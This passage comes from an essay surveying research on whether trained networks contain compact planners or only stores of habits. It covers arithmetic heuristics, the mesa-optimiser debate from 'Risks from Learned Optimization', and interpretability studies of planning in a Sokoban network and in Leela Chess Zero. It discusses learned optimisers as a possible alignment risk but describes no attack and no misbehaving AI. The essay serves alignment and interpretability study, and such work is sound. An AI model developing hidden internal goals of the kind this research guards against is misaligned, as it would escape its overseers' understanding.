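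This could reflect the training text, of which 58 per cent was rich in facts and 20 per cent was code, so Roberts and colleagues varied the proportions. More code raised the best model size for coding, but the best size for knowledge was still larger when code and fact-rich text each made up the same share. They could run this check only at the smallest compute budget. They also used code as a stand-in for reasoning in general, and code has a long tail of its own. The best model size also seemed to be larger for benchmarks that covered more programming languages, and hence rarer ones.

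Other evidence comes from tracing answers back to training documents. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2024) estimated how much each of 5 million documents influenced the answers of two models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and they differed from one question to the next. For simple mathematics, documents that influenced the answer to one problem tended to influence answers to others of the same type, and they usually showed a method, such as a formula or a piece of code, rather than the answer.

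So the models had learned procedures that they could reuse with new numbers, which is the kind of generality a planner would need. But this doesn't show that all reasoning runs on one shared procedure. A method for finding the slope of a line works for many different lines but doesn't help prove that a number is prime. A model could learn thousands of such methods, each much more widely useful than a fact, and still have no compact core.

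Both results concern what a model needs in order to learn something, but not how the trained network organizes what it has learned. Facts and skills could have very different requirements and still be stored in the same weights.

### Skills that look like collections of facts

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2025) found that several language models do arithmetic without using anything like its rules, even though those rules are so short that arithmetic ought to be the best case for a compact skill. The models instead use a "bag of heuristics", a collection of neurons that each respond to a simple numerical pattern and make certain answers more likely. For example, when the problem is 226 − 68, one neuron might make every answer from 150 to 159 more likely, and another every answer that ends in 8. Both neurons make the correct answer, 158, more likely, though neither computes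 the difference.

Such a bag of heuristics is much smaller than a table of every possible sum, gives answers to sums the model has never seen, and sits in a fairly small share of the neurons. But an analyst would have to list the heuristics, because the model does not use the method taught in school. This fits the damage that Merullo and colleagues' edit did to arithmetic. However, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that models represent numbers as points on a helix and can add them by something like rotation, which is a much more unified method. In either case, a trained network will not necessarily use a short procedure for a task just because one exists.

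Longer reasoning also seems to depend on familiar patterns. In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo 2 13B on school mathematics problems and on unusual versions of them that used longer numbers, decimals or binary. The model wrote out its reasoning before each answer (chain of thought). Its accuracy fell from 82.0 per cent on the original problems to 25.6 per cent on the unusual versions.

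Binary and longer numbers make a problem harder for anyone, so some of that fall is not evidence of memorisation. Li and colleagues therefore also looked at individual wrong tokens. For each one, they took the model's 20 most probable tokens at that point and compared their probabilities with how often each followed the same preceding words in the training data. In one counting problem, the model wrongly wrote that a fruit was "appearing 5" times. The rankings by probability and by frequency agreed closely, which suggests that the model continued a common phrase instead of counting. Such local habits were the strongest measured influence on up to 67 per cent of wrong tokens, depending on the task. These are correlations, and they come from mistakes, where habits are likely to be most visible, but they still make it hard to see the model's reasoning as cleanly separate from a store of facts.

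Even a real skill may have no clear boundary in the weights. Eric Michaud, whose hope for dense mechanisms motivates much of the argument, tested this with Asher Parker-Sartori and Max Tegmark in *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) by trying to cut general networks down to smaller ones that kept only a chosen skill. Often they could not isolate the skill by keeping some components and deleting the rest. Pruning could still beat the usual alternative, training a small model to imitate the large one, and an additional penalty during training helped gather a skill into fewer components. So developers cannot count on finding a boundary, but they may be able to create one, much as Apple's engineers did for rare facts.

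The same paper includes an experiment on an artificial task in which complicated skills build on simpler ones. Networks learned a complicated skill much faster when trained on the whole range of tasks than on that skill alone. If language works similarly, a cognitive core might need broad training even if it could later do without most of what it had learned. That would explain why small models learn so well from solutions written by large ones.

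### What kind of compactness is this?

These results mostly support compactness in the sense that reasoning relies on parts of the network that are used often. A direction's average curvature is close to a direct measure of how widely the network relies on it, and logical reasoning survived an edit that kept the high-curvature directions. Apple's anchor is also active for every question, while most of its memory bank is not used.

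They give little support to the idea that reasoning has a short description. If a billion parameters are enough for Karpathy's core, at 16 bits each they take up 2 gigabytes, about twice the size of the route planner's entire map. A core of that size would be convenient to run on a phone, but nobody could read it the way they could read 500 bytes of code. Parts of it could turn out to be simple, like the rotations that may carry out addition, but researchers have to discover each simplification separately.

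The best examples of something confined to a few parts of a model are stores of facts that engineers set apart on purpose. No one has isolated reasoning in the same way, and Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark's attempts to cut out single skills suggest that it will often be difficult. The removal experiments can reduce recitation and the recall of rare facts while leaving most logic intact, but this controls memory and requires deleting a great many pieces of several weight matrices. None of these experiments found a small set of parts that controls reasoning.

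Solving problems well also differs from pursuing a goal. A pocket calculator, for example, does only the first. Each benchmark question supplies an aim, such as finding the total number of sheep or the value of a Boolean expression, and the model is finished once it answers. To pursue a goal, a system has to keep track of an outcome as circumstances change and choose actions based on whether they lead to it. A model might do this with the same machinery it uses for logic puzzles, with separate machinery, or with a large collection of habits. Neither its benchmark scores nor the results of removing its stored facts would distinguish these possibilities.

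## Would training produce a search procedure or a store of habits?

Suppose a program has to give the best first move from any cell to any other in a maze of 1,000 cells on a square grid. It could store all the answers in a table. There are a million pairs of start and goal, and each needs one of four directions, which takes 2 bits, so the table takes 2 million bits. The program could instead store a map and work out each route when needed. The map takes 4,000 bits, with one bit for each of a cell's four sides to record whether it has a wall. A route-finding procedure as long as the satellite navigation program's 500 bytes would add another 4,000 bits. The map and procedure together would be 250 times smaller than the table.

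Search procedures are also slower. The procedure marks the goal 0, every cell one move away 1, every unmarked cell one move further 2, and so on until it reaches the start. Any opening from the start to a lower-numbered cell is a best first move. A path of 200 cells takes about 200 sequential rounds, while looking up the move in the table takes one step.

On the other hand, the table is hard to correct. Suppose someone blocks the far end of a 20-cell corridor, and the best route from the corridor to 300 other cells ran through that end. If the only other route leaves by the near end, the first move from each of the 20 cells towards each of the 300 is now in the opposite direction. The map needs only one new wall, but at least 6,000 entries in the table are wrong.

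The better design depends on how the program will be used. One full run of the marking procedure gives the best first move from every cell to a single goal, so filling in the table takes 1,000 runs. The planner needs at most one run per question, so the table saves work overall only if the maze stays the same for much more than 1,000 questions. If the goal never changes, the table needs only 1,000 entries, or 2,000 bits, which is half the size of the planner's map alone.

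Nobody decides whether a neural network will end up with something like the map and procedure or something like the table. *Gradient descent*, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts the weights in whatever direction slightly reduces the error, and researchers disagree about which of the two it tends to produce.

### The argument from compression

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave the best-known argument that training could produce a planner in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They count a system as an optimiser only if it searches internally for outputs or plans that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimiser by this definition because its designer did the search that produced it.

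One argument for expecting a search procedure is that training tends to favour simple solutions. Some tasks require very complicated behaviour, and a search procedure is a compressed version of all the behaviour it can generate. For example, a network might have to output a path through one particular maze. If the maze is long and complicated, listing every turn takes a long description, whereas a general method for solving mazes is short. Strong enough pressure for short descriptions might therefore produce a general maze solver even though training contained only one maze.

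A sensible route through a grid maze never doubles back, so each move has at most three options and takes at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits to record. A memorised route is therefore shorter than a 4,000-bit search procedure until it reaches about 2,500 moves, and no direct route through a 1,000-cell maze is that long. Compression alone gives a much stronger reason to expect search when the tasks vary.

Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model of the effect of variety. Suppose that training can supply P bits of selection, where each bit halves the set of behaviours still under consideration, and that there are N kinds of task, each of which needs a different behaviour. A network that can perform x bits of selection for itself costs f(x) bits of training to produce. Training has to spread the remaining bits over all N kinds of task, but the network can apply its full x bits to each task as it arises.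 The total for each task is therefore

(P − f(x))/N + x

If there are N kinds of task and each bit of search ability takes 1,000 bits of training, adding one bit of search leaves each task with 1,000/N fewer bits for its own habits but gives every task 1 bit of search ability. This is a net gain when N is greater than 1,000. The model overstates the advantage of search because it assumes that no habit is useful for more than one kind of task. In practice, a habit such as checking the units in a calculation helps with thousands of tasks.

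Training may also push language models toward search because people plan, and people wrote most of the training text. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a system able to predict human decisions might reuse the same machinery to make decisions of its own.

The same paper also gives reasons to expect habits. Developers spend far more computation on training a model than on any one run of it, which favours doing the work during training and leaving the network with "highly-tuned heuristics". Gradient descent would also have to reach a planner through small improvements, and a search procedure may be useless until much of it is in place. That obstacle looks smaller in the maze, because a planner limited to five rounds already answers correctly for every goal within five moves. It could be larger in tasks where partial plans earn no reward.

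### Why computation may matter more than length

In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), Ivan Vendrov objects to the compression argument. He argues that people expect search because they think of training as programming. Programmers like short code because their time costs more than the computer's. Training, by contrast, selects for the best result within a fixed limit on computation, and it has billions of weights to use. His example limit is 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Any computation or memory used for search is unavailable for running a better set of habits.

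With 50 steps, the maze program could mark cells up to 50 moves from the goal. It could find paths of about 100 moves by searching from both ends, but not paths of 200.

A faster method, though, is to work out which cells lie within one move of each other, combine these links to find pairs within two moves, and then go on to four, eight and so on. Eight doublings cover 256 moves. More generally, *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) notes that a transformer can determine which points in a network of links are connected if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. But the doubling method has to keep track of a million pairs instead of 1,000 cells. At one bit per pair, that takes 125 kilobytes, and each doubling done directly takes up to a billion operations. This exceeds Vendrov's illustrative budget. Large models today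 have much bigger budgets, but each still has a limit for a single *forward pass*, the run through all the layers that produces one token. Transformers also learn such algorithms only with the right data, as the paper's full title states.

A standard transformer also has no loops. *Searching for Search*, a 2022 post by researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, points out that its layers do not share weights, so training has to learn a subroutine again for every layer that uses it. An ordinary program can store the marking step once and repeat it 200 times, but a transformer that marked one round of cells per layer would need 200 copies. If each copy took 4,000 bits, the copies and the map would take 804,000 bits, and the saving over the table would fall from a factor of 250 to about 2.5. An analyst who noticed that the layers all do the same thing might still be able to describe the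 planner briefly, but training would have had to learn all 200 copies.

*What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, argues that training favors solutions with short descriptions. If a solution depends on only a few weights, the others can take any value, so many settings of the network implement it and training is more likely to find one. For example, if every weight were a single bit, a solution that fixed 8,000 weights would be compatible with 2^1,992,000 times as many settings as one that fixed 2 million.

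This would settle the question if training picked settings at random and both solutions were available within a forward pass, but neither assumption is safe. In the comments on his post, Vendrov says he thinks large networks generalise because gradient descent finds functions that are small by a mathematical measure of size, which is not the same as having a short description. He also points out that it is hard to say what the short description of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters would be.

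The evolution of a species that plans may not show that training would produce search, either. The human genome can hold at most about 750 megabytes, far too little to list the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, so evolution had to compress. Gradient descent sets each weight directly, so it doesn't face this limit. Vendrov concedes that search might beat habits in randomised mazes, where there are few regularities for habits to exploit. His argument also allows for goals without search. A thermostat, for example, acts on the difference between the temperature and a target without comparing alternative plans.

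### Doing the work in advance

Beren Millidge, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, gives the clearest account of what separates the two designs. A direct optimiser solves each new problem when it arises. In a situation s, it chooses

a* = argmaxₐ R(s, a)

where R scores the action a. An amortised optimiser instead learns a function f from examples of situations and good actions, by finding the weights φ that minimise

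Σᵢ L(f_φ(sᵢ), aᵢ)

where L measures how far the function's answer is from the example. After training, it only has to compute f_φ(s), so the cost of learning is spread over every later use.

A direct optimiser for chess needs only the rules and a great deal of computation, while an amortised one must be trained on millions of games. With unlimited computation, the direct optimiser finds the best move, but the amortised one only summarises its examples perfectly and may still go wrong in positions unlike any of them.

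Millidge expects advanced AI to combine explicit search with amortised computation, meaning learned habits, and to rely mostly on the habits, as he thinks people do. Game-playing programs such as AlphaGo already use a learned network to suggest moves for an explicit search to examine. Search can also produce the habits, as in AlphaZero, whose network learns by imitating the results of its own searches. An analyst who examined only that network might not find a planner, even though planning produced nearly everything the network does well.

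Millidge thinks the fixed length of the forward pass and the lack of recurrence hinder powerful search inside current networks. He also thinks amortised systems are likely to be safer than planners, because their behaviour should stay closer to their training data, while a planner with enough computation can arrive at something entirely new. So although a planner would be more compact than a large collection of habits, it might also be more dangerous.

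A short description also doesn't make behaviour predictable. Vendrov's example is the rule that halves an even number and replaces an odd number n with 3n + 1. Starting from 26, the rule reaches 1 in 10 steps, but from 27 it climbs as high as 9,232 and takes 111 steps. Someone could understand this rule completely and still have to run it to learn what it will do. The same might be true of a planner whose code an analyst had read in full.

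### How much of the work a short procedure can do

Exhaustive search, which tries every plan and keeps the best, is about the shortest planning procedure there is. A job with 20 steps and 30 options at each step has 30²⁰, or about 3.5 × 10²⁹, possible plans. A computer that checked a billion of them a second would need about 11 trillion years. Given a list of the two sensible options at each step, it would have only 2²⁰, or about a million, plans to check and would finish in about a thousandth of a second.

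The difference comes entirely from knowing which options are sensible, and that knowledge may be long-tailed. For instance, an electrician tracing a fault draws on knowledge of the quirks of old fuse boxes and the shortcuts builders took in the 1970s. If each kind of job needs its own rules of thumb, a search procedure could be short to describe and in constant use while nearly all the skill was in those rules.

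Wentworth answers that a general method can generate many of the rules of thumb. He defines general-purpose search as a process that takes a goal from a broad range and returns a plan that achieves it, by any method. For example, people planning a trip to the shops look for the constraint that matters most, such as finding a gap in the calendar, satisfy it first, and fill in the details later, rather than listing every possible trip.

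*Relaxation* means dropping some of a problem's constraints and using the answer to the easier problem as a guide. If a maze had no walls, reaching a goal 12 rows and 8 columns away would take 20 moves, so no route through the actual maze can take fewer. If a planner has already taken 15 moves to reach a cell at that distance from the goal, any route that continues from there will take at least 35 moves in total. If it has already found a route of 30, it can stop exploring from that cell. The A* algorithm uses estimates like this to decide which cells to examine next.

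This rule works for any pair of start and goal in the grid, which illustrates Wentworth's claim that useful heuristics tend to depend on the environment but not on the goal. But it works badly in a maze full of long detours, where the walls cause most of the difficulty. Relaxation also requires the planner to know the constraints. In a maze they are all on the map, but an electrician has to learn them, so relaxation can shorten the list of heuristics without removing the need for world knowledge.

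Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pressed this objection in an exchange with Wentworth. A model limited to 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or perhaps a million, but most of the work would be generating good candidates. Narrowing 10¹⁰⁰ plans to one takes about 332 bits of selection. Choosing the best of a million takes about 20, so the process that proposes the million would have to supply the other 312.

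A small amount of search can still matter a great deal. If the quality of the proposals follows a bell curve, the best of a million will on average be nearly five standard deviations above the mean, provided the planner can tell which is best. But an analyst who understood only how the model compares proposals would know why it preferred one of them, not why the other 10¹⁰⁰ possibilities never came up.

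Shah also asked why the heuristics would be independent of the goal. If training always rewards the same outcome, gradient descent could build in shortcuts that work only for that outcome. The maze example supports his point, since the table for one fixed goal was smaller than the map.

Wentworth replied that a planner with one final goal still needs many intermediate ones. A driver going from Los Angeles to Seattle might first look for a route to Sacramento. If a planner breaks problems up this way, it will keep calling itself with new goals, so a procedure that accepts any goal is useful even when the final one never changes. Shah accepted that a trained system could work like this, but he expected real ones to be more closely tuned to their training tasks, with search in a minor role.

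Wentworth answers the claim that a fixed goal makes general search pointless, but he does not show that training would produce general search. A network could also memorise how to reach the intermediate goals that come up most often. Wentworth describes such stored solutions as another useful trick for speeding up search.

Part of the disagreement is about what "search" means. Vendrov reserves the word for processes that evaluate many candidates, so a person who considers a few dozen and relies on analogy hardly counts. Wentworth includes that person because the method works for almost any goal. *Searching for Searching for Search* tries to write a definition that covers every plausible case and produces one too broad to use. It argues that a forward pass can only approximate an open-ended search with a limited series of heuristics, so a network may have no sharp boundary between searching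 and following habits. The post suggests looking instead for individual steps, such as generating, evaluating or eliminating options. Finding one of these steps would be informative, but it would not show that the network contains a complete planner with a readable goal.

### One general method or many special ones

In *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, the pseudonymous writer DragonGod asks the same question about intelligence as a whole. DragonGod mainly uses "compact" to mean not composed of many narrow problem-solvers. That differs from all four senses used so far, so "unified" is a better word for it here. The separate word helps to describe cases like AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable explanation of its observations. AIXI can be defined in a few lines, but DragonGod does not count it as unified, and no computer could run it.

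DragonGod leans towards the view that general intelligence is an ensemble. People recognise faces with specialised machinery, and damage to it can leave someone unable to tell faces apart but still able to recognise other objects. This machinery becomes more specialised during infancy. At six months, babies are about as good at recognising monkey faces as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. But DragonGod also notes that in people born blind, the visual part of the brain can take on other work, such as reading braille.

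DragonGod also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. The usual reply is that real problems are not a random sample, because they share structure that a good method can exploit. DragonGod accepts this but suspects that the world has too little shared structure for one method to suffice. One commenter questions whether having structure to exploit means that a single method will be enough. A flat plain with a hundred tall, thin spikes has plenty of structure, but a climber has to learn where each spike is.

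The same commenter also describes three possibilities rather than two. An intelligent agent might apply one process to everything, have a fixed set of specialised skills, or have a general way of making new specialised skills. The commenter thinks people are partly like the third. DragonGod replies that this was roughly what the ensemble hypothesis meant.

An agent that makes its own skills is hard to interpret because the skills could be as numerous as the tasks, even if the process that makes them is short to describe. In a language model, much of that process lies outside the network. Gradient descent takes a few lines of code, and the weights contain what it produced. Intelligence could therefore have a compact source even if no trained model is compact. A model that had learned to build new skills while working on a task would be an exception, since it would contain such a process itself.

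### Search in written steps

The limits on sequential steps apply to a single forward pass. A model that writes out a chain of thought performs a new pass for every token and reads what it has already written, so 1,000 tokens give it 1,000 passes in sequence. Each pass uses the same weights, so the model can learn a step once and then repeat it. The text also serves as memory for intermediate results, which Hubinger and colleagues had listed as a factor that would favour search. In the maze, a model could write down each cell it visits and go back when it reaches a dead end, without 200 copies of the procedure.

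*Let Me Think!* (2025) proves that one long chain of thought can decide which of two places in a network is connected to a starting point, using a length no greater than some fixed power of n, the size of the problem. A majority vote among many chains of fixed length does hardly better than guessing on large problems, even if the number of chains also grows as a power of n. Each short chain covers too little of the network, and running more of them doesn't extend how far each one reaches. Results of this type generally rest on conjectures in complexity theory that mathematicians widely believe but haven't proved.

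*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) trained transformers on random networks of 5 to 35 points joined by one-way links, with breadth-first search, which is essentially the marking procedure, written out as a chain of thought. Accuracy was perfect at every size tested when the length of the written record grew in proportion to the number of links times the logarithm of the number of points. For 1,000 cells with about 1,000 openings between them, the same formula gives roughly 10,000 symbols, ignoring constant factors. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) analyses how training produces depth-first search, which follows one route to its end before backtracking, in a transformer's weights when the model has to write out its steps.

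*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) found that writing out steps helped only on problems where each calculation depends on the one before, not on problems that a network can solve in parallel. It also cites a 2021 experiment in which a model with 6 billion parameters scored 20.6 per cent on school mathematics when it showed its working, and 5.2 per cent when researchers trained it to give only the answer.

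These results remove one of the main objections to search, but they do not show that ordinary chains of thought are searches. To count as search in the sense used here, the text would have to contain options, some evaluation of them and a choice that depends on that evaluation. A model can write out a familiar recipe from beginning to end without considering any alternative. Lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare nevertheless list chain of thought among search methods, next to techniques that explicitly compare candidates, and Millidge describes it as a very basic form of direct optimisation.

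Even when a model writes out its search, each forward pass still has to propose the next option and judge how promising it is. In the job with 30 options at each step, the knowledge of which two are sensible would still be in the network. Writing moves the loop and the intermediate results out of the network, but these would be the shortest part to describe, and the long tail of heuristics stays inside.

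A model can also take the extra steps without putting them into words. In *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025), a transformer solves a similar connection problem by feeding its own activations back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. One such "continuous thought" can represent several possible routes at once, so the model can explore them in parallel rather than one at a time, as it would have to in written text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes a related design that runs the same layers repeatedly, and reports that it can carry out any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of iterations. Either design would give a model the sequential steps that search needs without leaving a written record of them.

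## Have planners been found inside trained networks?

Several groups have looked for planning inside trained networks, and the fullest account so far concerns a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small warehouse. The worker can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and the level becomes unsolvable. Pushing the nearest box to the nearest target may also block the other three. A good player therefore works out most of the solution before pushing anything.

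### A network with a board inside it

The network is a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a design that Guez and colleagues published in 2019. It has three layers, each with 32 *channels*, which are grids with one number for each square of the board. To update a square, a layer mainly combines the numbers on that square and its eight neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. The three layers run in sequence three times before each move, and each pass through all three is called a tick. The network also keeps its activations from one move to the next.

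During training, the network earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box placed on a target, and lost 0.1 for every step. Training was *model-free*, meaning that nobody supplied a search procedure or a model of how the game responds to each move. But a DRC's design suits planning better than a standard transformer's, because a DRC can learn a planning operation once and apply it on every square and at every tick.

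Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, set three conditions for calling such a network a planner. It must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They trained probes to read, from the activations at each square, the direction from which the worker will next step onto it and the direction in which the worker will next push a box off it. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer held for one square. With five possible answers (four directions and "never"), it had 160 weights, too few to solve the puzzle by itself. The probes did far better than similar ones trained on the raw board. Their combined answers usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

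A probe can also detect information that has no effect on behaviour, so Bush and colleagues tested whether changing the plan would change what the network did. They built levels with a long route and a short one that the network normally took. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations on the squares of the short route, and the direction that led along the long route to the activations at its start. In the third layer, this made the worker walk the long route in 98.8 per cent of attempts and push a box along the long route in 80.6 per cent. Random directions of similar size worked in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of attempts, respectively.

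Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) ran a harder test on standard levels in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Their probe predicted at least 90 per cent of box pushes 50 steps before they happened. Edits were less reliable than on the specially built levels. Changing the planned direction of a box changed the worker's action accordingly in 49.3 per cent of cases. The figure rose to 82.5 per cent when the researchers tried all three other directions and counted any success that didn't immediately ruin the level. When they stopped enforcing a bad plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it.

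Extra time improves these activations, as it should if they are a plan under construction. When Bush and colleagues held the worker still for five steps at the start of a level, the probes' predictions of its later moves became more accurate over successive ticks. Taufeeque and colleagues found that six idle steps raised the success rate by 4.7 per cent and helped more on levels with long solutions. On levels the network solved only with the extra time, it had otherwise pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early.

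The network also seems to gain planning time without help. Early in a level, the worker often walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step lowers the score. During these circles the plan grows by about 2.0 squares per step, compared with 1.4 at matched moments in other levels. Giving the network six idle steps at the start eliminates about three quarters of the early circles, which suggests that most of them serve as planning time.

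### How a plan grows and shrinks

Probes can show that a plan exists but not how the network makes it. To find out, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied the network's weights in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They inspected all 96 channels and found that they could read many of them without a probe. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number on a square means the worker will push a box right from there.

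| Type of channel | Number | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Future pushes in one direction |
| Worker movement | 10 | Future steps in one direction |
| Combined | 29 | Future movement in two or more directions |
| Next action | 8 | The worker's next move |
| Objects | 8 | Mainly targets, sometimes boxes or the worker |
| Unlabelled | 21 | No clear pattern |

The first three types make up the 59 *path channels*, which hold the plan. The weights between them extend it. Number the squares of a row from left to right, and let rₓ be the value of a "box right" channel at square x. Leaving out turns and the details of how a layer combines its inputs, an update does roughly this:

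new rₓ = rₓ + f·rₓ₋₁ + b·rₓ₊₁ + eₓ − w·oₓ

The positive weights f and b extend a route forwards and backwards. The term eₓ is the input from the board, and oₓ is the combined value of the channels for the other three directions at the same square.

Suppose there is a box on square 2 and a target on square 7. The board input turns on square 2, because the box could start by moving right, and square 6, because a box pushed right from there lands on the target. The next update turns on squares 3 and 5, and the one after that turns on square 4, which joins the two ends into a complete route. Negative inputs stop the route from extending past the target or behind the box. This method is *bidirectional search*, which Bush and colleagues had already suspected from watching the plans develop.

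The same weights can undo a route that fails. eₓ is strongly negative at a wall, and f and b spread negative values along a route just as they spread positive ones, so the last few steps of a route that hits a wall fade. Taufeeque and colleagues followed this in one large level. The route extended backward from the target to a junction, where it continued straight rather than turning because the weights for going straight are larger. It then turned at a wall and ran into another wall. The negative value spread back and weakened the route at the junction, and the other branch grew until it met the route coming from the box.

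When the researchers forced the values at the second wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through it. They repeated this kind of edit across 512 levels, at moments when a route was fading next to a negative value. The edit prevented the fading in 85.1 per cent of cases in channels for long-term plans, and in 48.9 per cent of cases in channels for the next ten or so steps, where negative values also have other uses.

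The last term, −w·oₓ, selects between routes. If two routes would take a box from the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other, and soon only the one with the slightly higher value is still active. When the researchers set the weights between the two routes to zero, both stayed active.

It is debatable whether all this amounts to search. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that it did not. They found no representation of how good each plan was, and the extra time a level needed did not match the number of positions that the A* algorithm would examine. The 2025 paper argues that the values in the path channels partly serve as ratings of plans. It presents the network as a real example of a *mesa-optimiser*, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained system that is itself an optimiser.

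The later account seems to meet the definition of search used here, since the network generates competing routes, obstacles lower their values, targets raise them, and the highest value wins. But the network rates routes crudely. In one test, the researchers started it with two partly built routes, each two squares short of the target, and it chose the one with 13 moves over the one with 7. It usually picks short routes only because it finishes building them sooner.

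### A short rule in a network with little else to do

The Sokoban network is the best evidence so far that training can produce a planner with a short description. Its rule for extending, abandoning and choosing routes can be stated in a few lines, and many of its weights contribute little to that rule. About 0.8 million of its 1.29 million weights are in an output stage that turns the final activations into a move. A probe with 135 weights can replace that stage and choose the same move 77.9 per cent of the time.

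Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, developed similar path channels and extension weights, so the planner doesn't seem to be an accident of one training run. In the original network, the mutual suppression between routes formed within the first 19 million of 2 billion training steps. So gradient descent can reach a planner through small improvements, at least with this architecture.

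Researchers can adjust how far the plan extends as well as the plan itself. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, and on much larger ones its routes faded before their ends could meet. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update and maintain the plan by 1.2, and the network could then solve a 40-by-40 level that it had previously failed. Multiplying them by 1.4 instead made the plan get stuck in a loop. This control is more impressive than steering by trial and error because the researchers knew why the routes were failing.

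However, the planner is spread through the network, with path channels in all three layers. Erasing what these channels carried over from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. Erasing only 37 of the path channels, chosen at random, still cut it by 41.3 per cent. Planning occupies most of this network and is in constant use, but only because the network has no other job.

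The most important limitation for the argument about compactness is that Sokoban has almost no long tail. Its rules are few and simple, and the position of every object is visible. The network didn't have to learn millions of facts, so the experiment can't show whether training would keep a planner separate from them.

The explanation is also incomplete. Of the 96 channels, 21 have no label, and the labels only partly explain the others. When the researchers predicted the channels' activity from the objects on the board and the future moves, the correlation with the real activity was 0.66 for box-movement channels and 0.48 for combined ones, which they regard as lower bounds. They also don't know when or how the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the worker by one square sometimes changes the plan.

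The procedure works beyond its training levels, but only in Sokoban. With probes in place of the output stage, the network solved some levels with three to four times the usual area and number of boxes. However, it solved only 64 of the 484 test levels that were larger in both dimensions. Its weights encode the effect of each push, so the planner can't take another game's rules as input. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a DRC trained on a small version of Pac-Man and in a different type of network trained on Sokoban. Each network learned its planner separately, which suggests that the training process is more general than the planners it produced.

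### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a conventional search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network by itself. The network chooses a move in one forward pass and still achieves a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights, and it treats each of the 64 squares as a token. It learned by imitating the results of searches by an earlier version, so it should be a typical amortised policy.

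To test whether the chess network Leela looks ahead, Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles that each had a single winning move. They discarded those that a weaker network could solve, because simple habits might be enough for them, and kept only those of the rest that Leela solved, which left about 22,500. In a typical puzzle, the player sacrifices a piece, the opponent takes it, and the player then delivers checkmate.

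They then used *activation patching*, which works as follows:

1. Run the network on the puzzle and record how probable it considers the winning move.
2. Make a small change to the board, such as removing a pawn, that strongly affects Leela's choice but barely affects the weaker network's.
3. Run the network on the changed board and save its activations.
4. Run it on the original puzzle again, but replace the activations for one square in one layer with the saved ones.

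If patching a square makes the winning move much less probable, the network needed information in that square's activations. The changed square mattered most in early layers, and the square where the first move would land mattered most in late layers. In the middle layers, the network depended heavily on the square where the *third* move would land, even though that square might still be empty. Patching it in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the winning move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Patching the most sensitive of the remaining 61 squares reduced the log odds by 0.55 on average, which would lower the same probability only to 37 per cent.

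Jenner and colleagues also traced how this information travels. Attention layers contain units called *heads*, which copy information from one token to another. One head often copies this information from the third move's square to the first move's square, where the network needs it to choose a move. When the researchers deleted that link, one of about 1.5 million in a forward pass, the log odds of the winning move fell by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of puzzles.

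Other heads follow the movement patterns of knights, bishops and rooks, and seem to compute what a piece could do after the third move. Blocking this for the relevant piece had a similarly large effect in 60 per cent of the longer puzzles. A probe identified the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for probes on a network with random weights.

This is strong evidence of look-ahead in positions chosen to require it, but little evidence of how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary games. Jenner and colleagues also did not test whether the network compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025) tested this in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using 609 puzzles with two roughly equally good first moves. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other, as we would expect if it were comparing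 them. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though those of the seventh were faint.

Cruz's results make a short description of Leela's look-ahead seem less likely. Different heads mattered depending on which moves landed on the same square and whether the line ended in checkmate. There is some reuse, since the head that links the third move to the first also seems to link the fifth move to earlier ones when the pattern of captures is similar. But a general look-ahead procedure shouldn't need to distinguish so many cases, and Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching. A few small parts of the network, including some individual heads, have an outsized effect on its look-ahead, but nobody has yet described the whole procedure. It would also be of no use outside chess, because piece moves are built into its heads.

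### When the plan loses the argument

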